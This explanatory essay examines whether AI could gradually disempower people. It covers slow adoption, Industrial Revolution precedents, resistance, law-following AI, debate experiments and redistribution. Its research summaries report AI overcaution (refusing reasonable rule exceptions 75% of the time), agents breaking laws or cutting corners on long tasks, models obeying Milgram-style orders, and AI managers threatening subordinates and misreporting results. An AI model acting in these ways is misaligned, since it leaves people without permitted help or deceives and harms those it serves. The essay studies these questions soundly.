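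AI systems that kept their earnings could come to own most of the world's wealth without stealing anything. If they started with 1% of all wealth and theirs grew by 10% a year while people's grew by 5%, they would overtake people after about 99 years. People would then be more than a hundred times as rich as at the start, but they would own less than half of all wealth, and their share would still be falling. Whether people should accept this depends on whether the systems would otherwise fight their owners. If a system reliably obeys, people don't need to pay it to avoid a fight, and any wages it kept would be income people could have had.

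## Have societies absorbed changes like this before?

In the last example, AI systems took about 99 years to overtake people's wealth, which would give a country time to rewrite its property laws several times. Many sceptics think that AI will change society slowly, even if the machines improve quickly. Others deny that human-level AI is possible, or point out that people have come through earlier economic upheavals richer.

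### Why a capable machine may change little at first

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" but still put it in the same class as electricity and the internet. They distinguish four stages that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require firms, laws and habits to change. A new method can appear suddenly, but each later stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

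Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electrification hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line. They also had to hire and train workers differently and give them more autonomy, and they learned how only by trial and error.

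The risk of harmful mistakes is another reason for delay. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In real hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of system that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

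AI also learns slowly when it has to learn from the world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each round of learning had to happen on roads with people on them. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, takes this to imply that every advance in AI must wait until people have widely deployed the one before. However, it also mentions that a superhuman AI programmer might have acquired general skills that let it improve in other fields with much less feedback.

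The electricity precedent is much better evidence about AI that people use as a tool than about AI that could reorganise a firm itself. Electrification took so long partly because people had to work out what a good electric factory looked like, and human-level AI could by definition do that kind of work itself. Firms absorb capable new employees within months, and a new firm has no old habits to unlearn. Running drug trials, building power stations and passing legislation would still take time.

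Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, and that people should keep them there. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats this argument and says that an AI system can't remove such limits by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also repeat their testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI did better than professional canvassers. That is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, although giving a few pence to charity is only slightly against a person's interests.

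### What firms had done with AI by 2026

AI should spread fastest in software development, where the tools are good, the users are technical and few regulations apply. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI agents led these developers to write eight times as many lines of code but release only 30% more software.

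Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing a programmer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people can rely on. AI has sped up the middle part only. Suppose a team spends a fraction $s$ of its time writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The team's output then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/8}.$$

A 30% rise implies that $s$ is about 26%, which fits the cited studies, where developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the same team would produce only about 36% more. The calculation is rough, because agents may write longer code than people and a single release can contain many improvements. But it shows why better coding alone might never make the other engineers unnecessary.

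Human-level AI could do the rest of the work too, so $s$ would approach 1 unless people kept some of it for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep some. Once AI can make a decision, every competitor can have it made cheaply, so firms will look for an advantage in harder decisions that still need people. Someone also has to be accountable for the product, and societies can require through law and custom that this be a human. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

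A warning against relying on this comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard poorly supervised agents as rare enough to be newsworthy, but they say nobody has good data on whether their use is growing. If it is, people may be giving up checking before AI can do it reliably.

Outside software, AI had spread widely but not deeply. A survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. These figures are old, but SIEPR's conservative estimate that about 20% of US firms use AI at all in 2026 also suggests that most of the economy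 had barely begun to reorganise. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026, one company had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers, although companies may have reasons not to report it.

These figures are evidence against the transition claim so far. If firms take decades to reorganise, legislatures have that long to respond. The strong and default claims are about where society ends up, so slow adoption in 2026 is compatible with both. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that AI's impacts may well be gradual at first, but that this would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

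### Could human-level AI be impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that societies will never have human-level AI to absorb. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their book, published in 2023, claims that such machines are mathematically impossible:

1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
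2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain and nervous system are a complex system.

They compare hoping to build human-level AI to hoping to build a perpetual motion machine, and they think machines will never match even a crow's general intelligence.

The first premise is the most doubtful. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes and reject them, but engineers built today's language models by training large networks on text, without starting from a model of anyone's brain, and these models do a good deal of work that once required a person. Part of their book is headed "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail", but three years later, AI systems in Hackenburg's study changed people's minds by text more effectively than elite debaters did.

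Results like these don't refute the book's conclusion. Persuading someone about one policy is a narrow task, and OpenAI's agents still fail at many of the research tasks they attempt alone. No number of successes at particular tasks can prove that a machine could do every task. But AI has advanced a long way without emulating a brain, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that emulation is the only route to general intelligence.

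The incompatibility claim also doesn't require machines to have everything that Landgrebe and Smith say they can't have. Some advocates of AGI expect it to have consciousness, emotions and a will of its own, but the clerks in the earlier example would lose their jobs to a system that handled insurance claims well and understood nothing. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines will never cope with the full range of human problems, though, there will always be other work for the clerks to look for, and the strong and default claims describe a world that can't exist.

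### Wages and laws in the Industrial Revolution

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the usual test case for whether a society can absorb machines that do people's work. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12% and did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830. He named the worst period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

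After that, wages caught up with output. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Labour's share of national income had fallen from about 60% to about half, but by 1900 it had returned to its earlier level.

Allen explains both periods with one model, in which people save out of profits and rents rather than wages. Inventions made factories and machines more valuable, so the return on capital rose from around 10% to more than 20%, and owners took a larger share of income and invested much of it. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with output. The model reproduces this rise in wages without including any effects of trade unions or Parliament.

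Other historians dispute the facts that Allen's model is meant to explain. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates of national income and found a much smaller gap between growth in output and growth in pay. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker grew by about 16% and the purchasing power of a worker's earnings grew by about 12%. Rival estimates of the rise in pay between 1780 and 1840 go as high as 46.5%, though Crafts doesn't think they are better than the ones he used.

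Crafts also found that labour's share hardly fell. That share is

$$\frac{wL}{pY} = \frac{w/p}{Y/L},$$

where $w$ is the wage, $L$ the number of workers, $Y$ output and $p$ the price of what the country produces. Allen had only the price of what workers bought. Suppose a weaver makes 100 yards of cloth, sells them for £100 and receives £50. Later he makes 120 yards, the price of cloth stays the same, and he receives £60. His share is still half. But if bread has become 20% dearer, his wage buys no more bread than before, and anyone who measured his share using the price of bread would think it had fallen. With the right prices, Crafts put labour's share at 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits did grow, from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

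If Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for both optimists and pessimists, because absorbing such slow growth does not show whether a society could absorb much faster growth. Before 1830, output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year, a rate at which it takes more than 170 years to double. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, output doubles about every four years.

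British institutions took even longer to change than wages did. The table counts the years from 1769, when Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine.

| Year | What Parliament did | Years since Arkwright's patent |
|---|---|---|
| 1824 | Repealed the ban on trade unions | 55 |
| 1833 | Appointed factory inspectors and barred children under nine from most textile mills | 64 |
| 1847 | Limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day | 78 |
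| 1867 | Gave many working men in towns the vote | 98 |
| 1871 | Gave trade unions secure legal status | 102 |
| 1880 | Made school compulsory up to the age of ten in England and Wales | 111 |
| 1908 | Created state pensions | 139 |

Some changes made workers' lives harder, such as the Poor Law of 1834, which pushed people who needed help into workhouses. The whole process took about five generations, so even the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect might not be long enough.

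The historical evidence for the default claim is mixed. People in industrial Britain did have to rebuild their institutions deliberately before they had safe work, schooling and pensions. But according to Allen, wages had begun to recover before most of that rebuilding.

### Why workers recovered and horses did not

Both kinds of recovery depended on employers needing workers. In Allen's model, investment eventually raised wages because the new factories could not run without people. Trade unions gained influence because strikes stopped production. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, think AI that can do every essential task differs from any "normal technology" because it removes the need for workers. They accept that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, blame slow adoption.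 But they expect the relationship between people and machines to change once machines can do everything.

One of their equations shows the change. The total amount of thinking that an economy can use, $S$, combines human work, $H$, with the work of AI:

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on human work, and $\omega$ determines how well AI can replace it. Suppose $\beta$ is one half, and there is one unit of human work and 1,000 units of AI. If $\omega$ is −1, $S$ is about 2. Adding more AI barely raises it, and removing people reduces it to zero. If $\omega$ is 1, $S$ is 500.5, and removing people reduces it only to 500. Even after steam engines and computers, $\omega$ stayed below zero for the economy as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect predict that it will stay there with AI too, because people will keep moving to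 tasks that machines can't yet do. We can't tell from history whether they are right, since no economy has ever had a positive $\omega$ for all its essential work.

Working horses are the rival precedent. Gregory Clark, one of the historians who dispute Allen's figures, writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that England had the most working horses, 3.25 million, in 1901, long after the railways arrived. Trains had replaced the stagecoach but created more work for horses, which pulled goods to and from the stations. Judging by that history, horses' work would have seemed safe in 1901. Then motor vehicles took over the remaining jobs, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million working horses. Clark observes that there was still some wage at which a horse could have competed with a lorry, but it would not have paid for the horse's feed.

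The comparison fails in several respects. Horses could not own shares in lorry companies or vote on whether to allow lorries. Their numbers fell largely because owners stopped breeding them, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. The economy had never been run for horses' benefit, so nobody had to take anything from them. Horses also had few skills and could not retrain for new work such as driving.

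Human-level AI would remove the last of these differences, since it could learn any new job as quickly as the people retraining for it. The other differences would remain as long as people's property and votes still counted when their work was no longer needed. So what happened to horses is a reasonable guide to what could happen to wages, but a poor guide to how people would respond.

### What if people fight back?

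Workers in the Industrial Revolution resisted mechanisation while capital accumulated. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their trade. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios leave out such resistance. He argues that every feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes losses worse, and that none leads people to organise against those losses.

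Adding such a feedback changes the arithmetic. In the earlier invented example, a 10% loss of economic influence grew to about 13% because each loss led to another a quarter of its size. Suppose instead that people win back a quarter of each loss, then relax and lose a quarter of what they have regained. The total is

$$10 - 2.5 + 0.6 - \dots = 8\%.$$

Resistance of this strength makes the loss smaller but doesn't prevent it.

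The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution but expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent it, and Duvenaud predicts mass activism followed by repression. Jedlička is right, however, that their main story leaves out effective opposition. He expects one camp to form that includes people whose living depends on AI, from company staff to suppliers, and another that includes people who have lost work or independence to it. Many in the second camp would be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the weavers were. American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use.

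He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour laws and social insurance might soften the shock, while China's Communist Party could control both how firms deploy AI and what people hear about it. Such differences make it less likely that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way at the same time.

Jedlička proposes separating two events that people usually treat as one. The technological singularity is the arrival of AI that improves itself explosively or can do whatever people can. The social singularity is the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of such AI become strong enough to change how AI develops, who uses it or how states govern it. The social singularity could come first and prevent the technological one, in which case the prediction of human-level AI would turn out false because it had alarmed enough people.

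Expectations about AI have already led to job cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. A social singularity would require much more, and Jedlička admits that its timing is unpredictable. By his definition, it would also be hard to recognise until afterwards, when everyone can see whether AI's course has changed.

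It is unclear whether resistance would make people safer. Parliament responded to the Luddites by making machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. The Swing rioters did better, though indirectly. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and the Reform Act widened the vote the following year, though most farm labourers could not vote until 1884. Jedlička thinks a failed revolt against AI could entrench the existing order for decades, and a successful one could provoke a counter-revolution. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies have often escaped traps created by their technologies but may not escape the next one.

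Resistance to human-level AI has the best chance if it comes early, because a strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers. People who organise in anticipation still have leverage that they would lose once AI replaced them. But expecting human-level AI can also speed up its development, if a government that believes a rival is close spends more to get there first. Protest in one country may move the work to another. If protesters turn to sabotage, a frightened government may introduce surveillance that makes later protest impossible.

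## What can safety research and social science do?

People might not need to strike or riot over AI if researchers could build systems that protect people's influence, or could at least detect its loss while people still had leverage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its operator would not be enough, because a society can drift away from what people want even while every AI system follows its instructions.

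Suppose twenty fishing boats share a bay, and each owner has a loyal AI system that finds the fish. Within five years the fish are gone, which no owner wanted, even though every system did what its owner asked. Better systems would only have emptied the bay sooner, because the owners needed a limit on the total catch. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how a whole society of people and machines could keep serving people. They admit that nobody yet has a convincing account of what success would be.

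More specific proposals would make AI systems answer to the law, to rules that protect people's influence, or to individual citizens.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

An army of AI systems that carried out every order would have no one to refuse one, as General Xu did. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call such systems "AI henchmen" and propose law-following AI instead. It would work loyally for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, but would refuse to break the law for them. They would start with high-stakes uses such as government, and with core parts of the law such as constitutional and criminal law.

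Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. Language models can already read statutes in ordinary English, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the relevant law, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the law impose duties on the agents themselves. That would be one answer to Veitch, who thinks the terms "legal" and "illegal" don't apply to what an autonomous system does. Making operators pay for harm afterwards works less well in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state.

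Law-following AI is still a proposal. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss what research it would need, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before governments entrust AI agents with power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

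Many current agents would probably fail that check. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests in which agents could break EU law. The agents mostly didn't refuse the illegal actions, which their developers' own policies also prohibited, although the results varied widely. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break EU law when given harmless requests, and it also found them less reliable than such work requires. It doesn't cover tasks with many steps, which would make up most of an agent's work in a ministry.

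Longer tasks give an agent more chances to cut corners. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) criticises tests that reward agents for finishing a task whether or not they followed the rules. Longer tasks also give people more time to pressure an agent. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an authority figure told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* reports that the models did so in a version of this experiment.

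AI can also be too obedient to rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests to get round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. They usually discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this often did not change whether they helped. A dictator who controlled the legislature could make persecution legal and then have law-following AI carry it out. Human officials sometimes quietly decline to enforce a cruel law, and law-following AI would remove that protection unless its designers found a way to keep it.

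Laws written for people may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

Even perfectly law-following AI would be a better defence against coups than against gradual disempowerment. Marlow Fruit broke no law when it stopped asking its managers to approve contracts. If parliament had required a human signature, a law-following system would have refused to trade without one. Such systems could therefore make protective laws harder to evade, but someone would still have to pass those laws and prevent their repeal.

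### Training AI to protect people's influence

Developers can set limits on their models that the law doesn't. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. A model trained this way works for its user within limits that its developer sets and can change. Ordinary citizens have no direct say in those limits.

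Martorell and colleagues tested how 24 models from American and Chinese developers respond when a user wants more power. They wrote 576 requests of three kinds. In some, the user would gain power without anyone losing any. In others, somebody else would lose power and the user would gain none. The rest were power grabs, in which the user would take power from someone, for instance by winning a promotion that displaces their boss. None specified a method, so a model couldn't object to the method.

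The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of power grabs. They refused 13.8% of power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society. This pattern makes sense if the aim is to stop would-be dictators, but it offers less protection against gradual disempowerment, which could consist of many small transfers of authority, each at the expense of one person.

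A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault, because people are entitled to compete for promotions. The models also refused 20.3% of comparison requests that shifted no power but were objectionable in other ways, and those that refused most in one category tended to refuse most in the others. Some of what looks like concern about power may therefore be general caution. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning and used another AI model to classify the answers. On a sample of 60, this classifier agreed with the majority of human annotators 88% of the time.

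Language models refuse direct requests to help with authoritarian projects more often than they refuse routine coding work on those projects. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments, such as building a system of mass surveillance. When asked directly, Claude and ChatGPT refused every time and Gemini refused most of the time, but Grok helped with half the requests and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. Euphemistic wording made the models only slightly more likely to help. But when asked for routine changes to software that had plainly been written for an authoritarian purpose, all five helped almost every time. Other language models scored the answers, and Hall hadn't yet checked their scores against human ratings.

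Hall also presents the case against training models to resist. The same request to "streamline content moderation" could come from an honest official or a repressive one, and a model often can't tell which. If it refuses both, a private company has overruled an elected government. Hall thinks models should get better at recognising what they are helping to build, and that democratic institutions, regulations and contracts should determine how they respond.

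Refusal is also unsuitable when nobody asks for anything objectionable. The insurance company that replaced its claims department only asked its AI system to handle claims. A model trained to protect human influence would have to turn down such ordinary work, or at least warn its user about the consequences. Customers might prefer a model that did neither, just as users in *Who's in Charge?* often liked conversations that risked disempowering them.

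### AI delegates

An AI delegate would answer to one person and represent that person's interests. Kulveit and colleagues hope that delegates could advocate faithfully for people and be fast enough to compete with the systems that are replacing them. If a benefits office rejected a claim overnight, the claimant's delegate could find the mistake in the letter and file an appeal by morning.

Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates but report no working example. AI assistants already draft letters and compare prices, but it matters who controls them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues whose title recommends building "agent advocates, not platform agents". An advocate takes its user's side, whereas a platform's agent may recommend the electricity supplier that pays the platform most.

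Other AI systems could also be reluctant to deal with delegates. When Martorell and colleagues rewrote their requests so that the user was an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for every kind of power-shifting request. At that rate, a model that refused 20 out of 100 such requests from people would refuse about 33 from agents. The odds rose by only about 43% for the comparison requests. This caution might be sensible, because the agents in the test were seeking power for themselves. A delegate that could prove it was acting for a particular person might be refused less often, but the experiment didn't test that.

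The larger difficulty for the owner is knowing whether the delegate is any good. Suppose a delegate makes 200 decisions a day and its owner checks five. If one decision in a hundred is bad, the owner will come across a bad one about every three weeks. But if one in 10,000 is a serious betrayal, such as signing away a legal right, the delegate will commit one about every 50 days, and the owner will come across one about every five and a half years and still have to recognise it. A second AI system could do the checking, but the owner would then have to decide which of the two to believe.

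### How well can people judge AI?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then researchers at OpenAI, argued that the field was neglecting this problem. They started from the aim of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Developers learn what people want largely by asking them questions, such as which of two answers is better. People can be irrational, emotional or biased when they answer, and a system trained on their judgements may learn their mistakes. Only experiments on people can settle how often this happens and which ways of asking reduce it.

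Irving and Askell proposed having people play the part of the machines instead of waiting for better AI. Much safety research at the time used video games and simple simulated worlds, but many of the human difficulties might appear only when people discussed questions of value in ordinary language. OpenAI announced that it was starting this research and hiring social scientists.

One method researchers wanted to test was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person who knows less than either system decides which answer is right. They hope that a judge who couldn't detect a lie alone will recognise it when the opposing system points it out. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Consultancy is closer to how most people use AI now.

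*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate and consultancy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The questions required expert knowledge, and the researchers designed the test so that judges wouldn't already know the answers. People answered before and after hearing the arguments. With debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a change unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028). With consultancy, their accuracy did not detectably change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). As the title indicates, weaker AI models that served as judges did not improve as the people did.

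The result is encouraging but modest. The debate group started about ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its gain may reflect a starting score that was low by chance. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so the experiment provides no evidence for the claim.

A larger experiment had a similar result on a subject people already had strong opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In 448 debate sessions, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The worst results came from people with mainstream views whose AI consultant argued against what they believed. Their accuracy fell from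 65.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that a persuasive adviser can lead people to abandon correct judgements.

Better AI may make this danger worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues, in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that consultancy can look worse than it is when researchers make the consultant defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen. It also reports that earlier studies in mathematics, coding and logic found a smaller advantage for debate.

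Even after debate, the judges of the COVID-19 claims were wrong about 30% of the time, which would be a poor standard for approving an AI system's decisions in a hospital or a ministry. These experiments also need questions with known answers so that researchers can score the judges, and there is no known answer to whether a new policy will leave people with less influence in twenty years. A company that saves money by removing human approval also has little reason to pay for a debate before each decision.

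### Signs that people are losing influence

To know whether any of these measures was working, governments would need a way to measure human influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Besides the labour share, they want to track AI's share of national income as a separate category, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people. Several of their indicators could also move in the worrying direction for harmless reasons:

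| Indicator | Worrying change | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Rises | The owners set the goals and can take the decisions back |
| Popular films, music and writing made mainly by people | Falls | People direct the AI systems that make the rest |
| Close relationships between people and AI | Become more common | People have them in addition to human friends |
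| Complexity of new laws | Rises | Parliament is regulating more subjects |

These indicators mostly measure what AI does, whereas *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with what people can do. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance if a faulty system disrupts the food supply.

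Chin and colleagues think control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They must be able to keep finding out what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. And the goals of an organisation's parts must fit together well enough.

In a hypothetical benefits office, officers decide 10,000 disability claims a year themselves. Three years later, an AI system drafts every decision and the officers approve them. The share of decisions made mainly by AI has risen from zero to nearly 100%, but the officers might still be reading each draft carefully and changing the bad ones.

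A better indicator would be the share of wrong decisions that people correct. Each year the office could draw 1,000 claims at random and have experienced officers decide them again without seeing the first decision. It could then check how many of the wrong decisions someone had already corrected after a colleague's objection or a claimant's appeal.

| In a sample of 1,000 claims | Before the AI system | Three years later |
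|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 20 |
| Already corrected | 30 | 4 |
| Share corrected | 60% | 20% |
| Still wrong | 20 | 16 |

Claimants are slightly better off than before because the AI system makes fewer mistakes, but people have become much worse at correcting the mistakes that remain. They now correct 20% of them, down from 60%. With so few mistakes in the sample, the 20% could be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction, but the drop is too large to be chance. The drop would matter if a faulty update caused 100 wrong decisions per thousand, because the office would leave 80 of them uncorrected instead of 40.

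The indicator measures only the influence of officers and claimants. Suppose parliament decides that chronic pain should count for more. Retraining the officers used to take a year, whereas the AI system applies the new rule overnight. Parliament now has more control over the office, while claimants have less. Chin and colleagues argue that control always belongs to somebody in particular, at a particular level, so a single score for "human influence" would hide this difference.

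*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests another test. Handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep the right to decide, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. The office could check the second condition by switching the system off for a week each year. If the officers used to decide 200 claims a week and can now manage only 30, the office is losing its ability to work without the system, even if it still corrects most mistakes.

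An office could manipulate any of these figures once its budget depended on them. For example, it might inflate its count of corrections by fixing spelling mistakes. The annual sample also depends on officers who know how to decide a claim without help, and after twenty years there might be none left.

Measuring control for humanity as a whole is much harder, because no one sets goals for humanity the way a minister can for a benefits office. The closest equivalent is an international agreement. The 2015 Paris Agreement to keep global warming well below 2°C shows that governments can set a common goal without being able to achieve it reliably. Humanity's control was limited before AI, so a low score would not show that AI had reduced it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares what AI can do with society's capacity to control it, but acknowledges that neither has an agreed unit of measurement.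 Researchers could more easily track one goal, such as ending a disease, and record whether governments get better or worse at reaching it.

### Simulated societies

Indicators show a loss of influence only after it has begun, but simulations might show one in advance. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google published *Generative Agents*, in which a language model played all 25 residents of a small imaginary town. The researchers gave one resident the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. She and other residents spread the word through unscripted invitations and conversations, and five of the twelve residents she had invited came at the right time.

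The town also shows why such results may not apply to people. The residents were unusually polite and seldom turned down a suggestion, probably because of how the developers had trained the model. A simulation of mass unemployment with the same residents might predict far too little protest. Simulated people don't get hungry or have children to feed, and because one model plays them all, they may share mistakes that real people would not. The model also learned to imitate people by training on text from societies that needed human work. Whether the organised resistance that Jedlička expects appears in such a simulation might depend on how the researchers described the characters.

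AI agents are more reliable subjects when the research is about AI agents themselves. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* put one AI system in charge of another that refused to do a task, and recorded whether the manager threatened its subordinate or lied about the result. The managers' behaviour depended strongly on which company had developed them. Anthropic's models neither made threats nor falsely claimed success. This is direct evidence of how these systems behave as managers in a test, but one manager with one subordinate is a much simpler setting than a society.

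Other simulations use equations instead of agents. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models governments that deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Each crisis uses up money and experts' time, so officials rely more on AI and become less able to question it. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Protective measures, such as procedures for challenging AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it.

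These dates follow from what the model assumes. A much simpler model can produce similar ones. Suppose an institution loses 4% of its capacity each year and can't recover once it has lost half. It reaches that point after

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.96} \approx 17 \text{ years.}$$

If protective measures reduce the annual loss to 2.3%, the institution takes about 30 years to reach the point of no return. The measures fail in this model only because they never reduce the loss to zero. If training new officials added 3% a year, the institution would never reach that point. Researchers would have to measure how quickly real offices lose and regain their skills to find out which assumption is realistic, and Sahoo's simulation doesn't include such measurements.

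## Which economic and political measures could keep people secure?

People who lost their wages to AI would need another source of income. A basic income would pay everyone regularly, with no conditions. Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake in the firms that own the machines, and a compute entitlement would give everyone the use of some computing capacity. Taxes on AI or capital could fund any of these, and who bears the cost depends on which tax is used.

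| Measure | Who pays | Who can take it away | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxpayers, who after full automation would mostly be owners of machines | The legislature | Consumption |
| Shares in capital | Existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink | The legislature, or whoever manages the shares | Consumption, and some influence if citizens can vote the shares |
| Compute entitlement | Owners of data centres, or a state that buys capacity from them | The legislature, or whoever runs the data centre | Consumption, and some influence if people run their own AI |
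| Tax on AI or capital | AI companies, their owners or their customers | The legislature, or firms that move abroad | Nothing by itself |

### How secure each income would be

Trials of basic income have generally found that it has little effect on how much people work and improves their well-being and security, according to Growiec and colleagues. But no trial could show how safe the payment would be from cuts in a country where nearly everyone lived on it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor faced a large deficit and cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Most Alaskans also had wages, so they could get by on a smaller dividend.

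Basic capital might be harder to take back. In one proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe, large firms would give part of their stock-market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to all citizens. The payments would grow with the firms' profits, without parliament having to debate them every year. Growiec and colleagues add that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate the supershares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Russia had this problem in the 1990s, after it gave each citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers built up large holdings.

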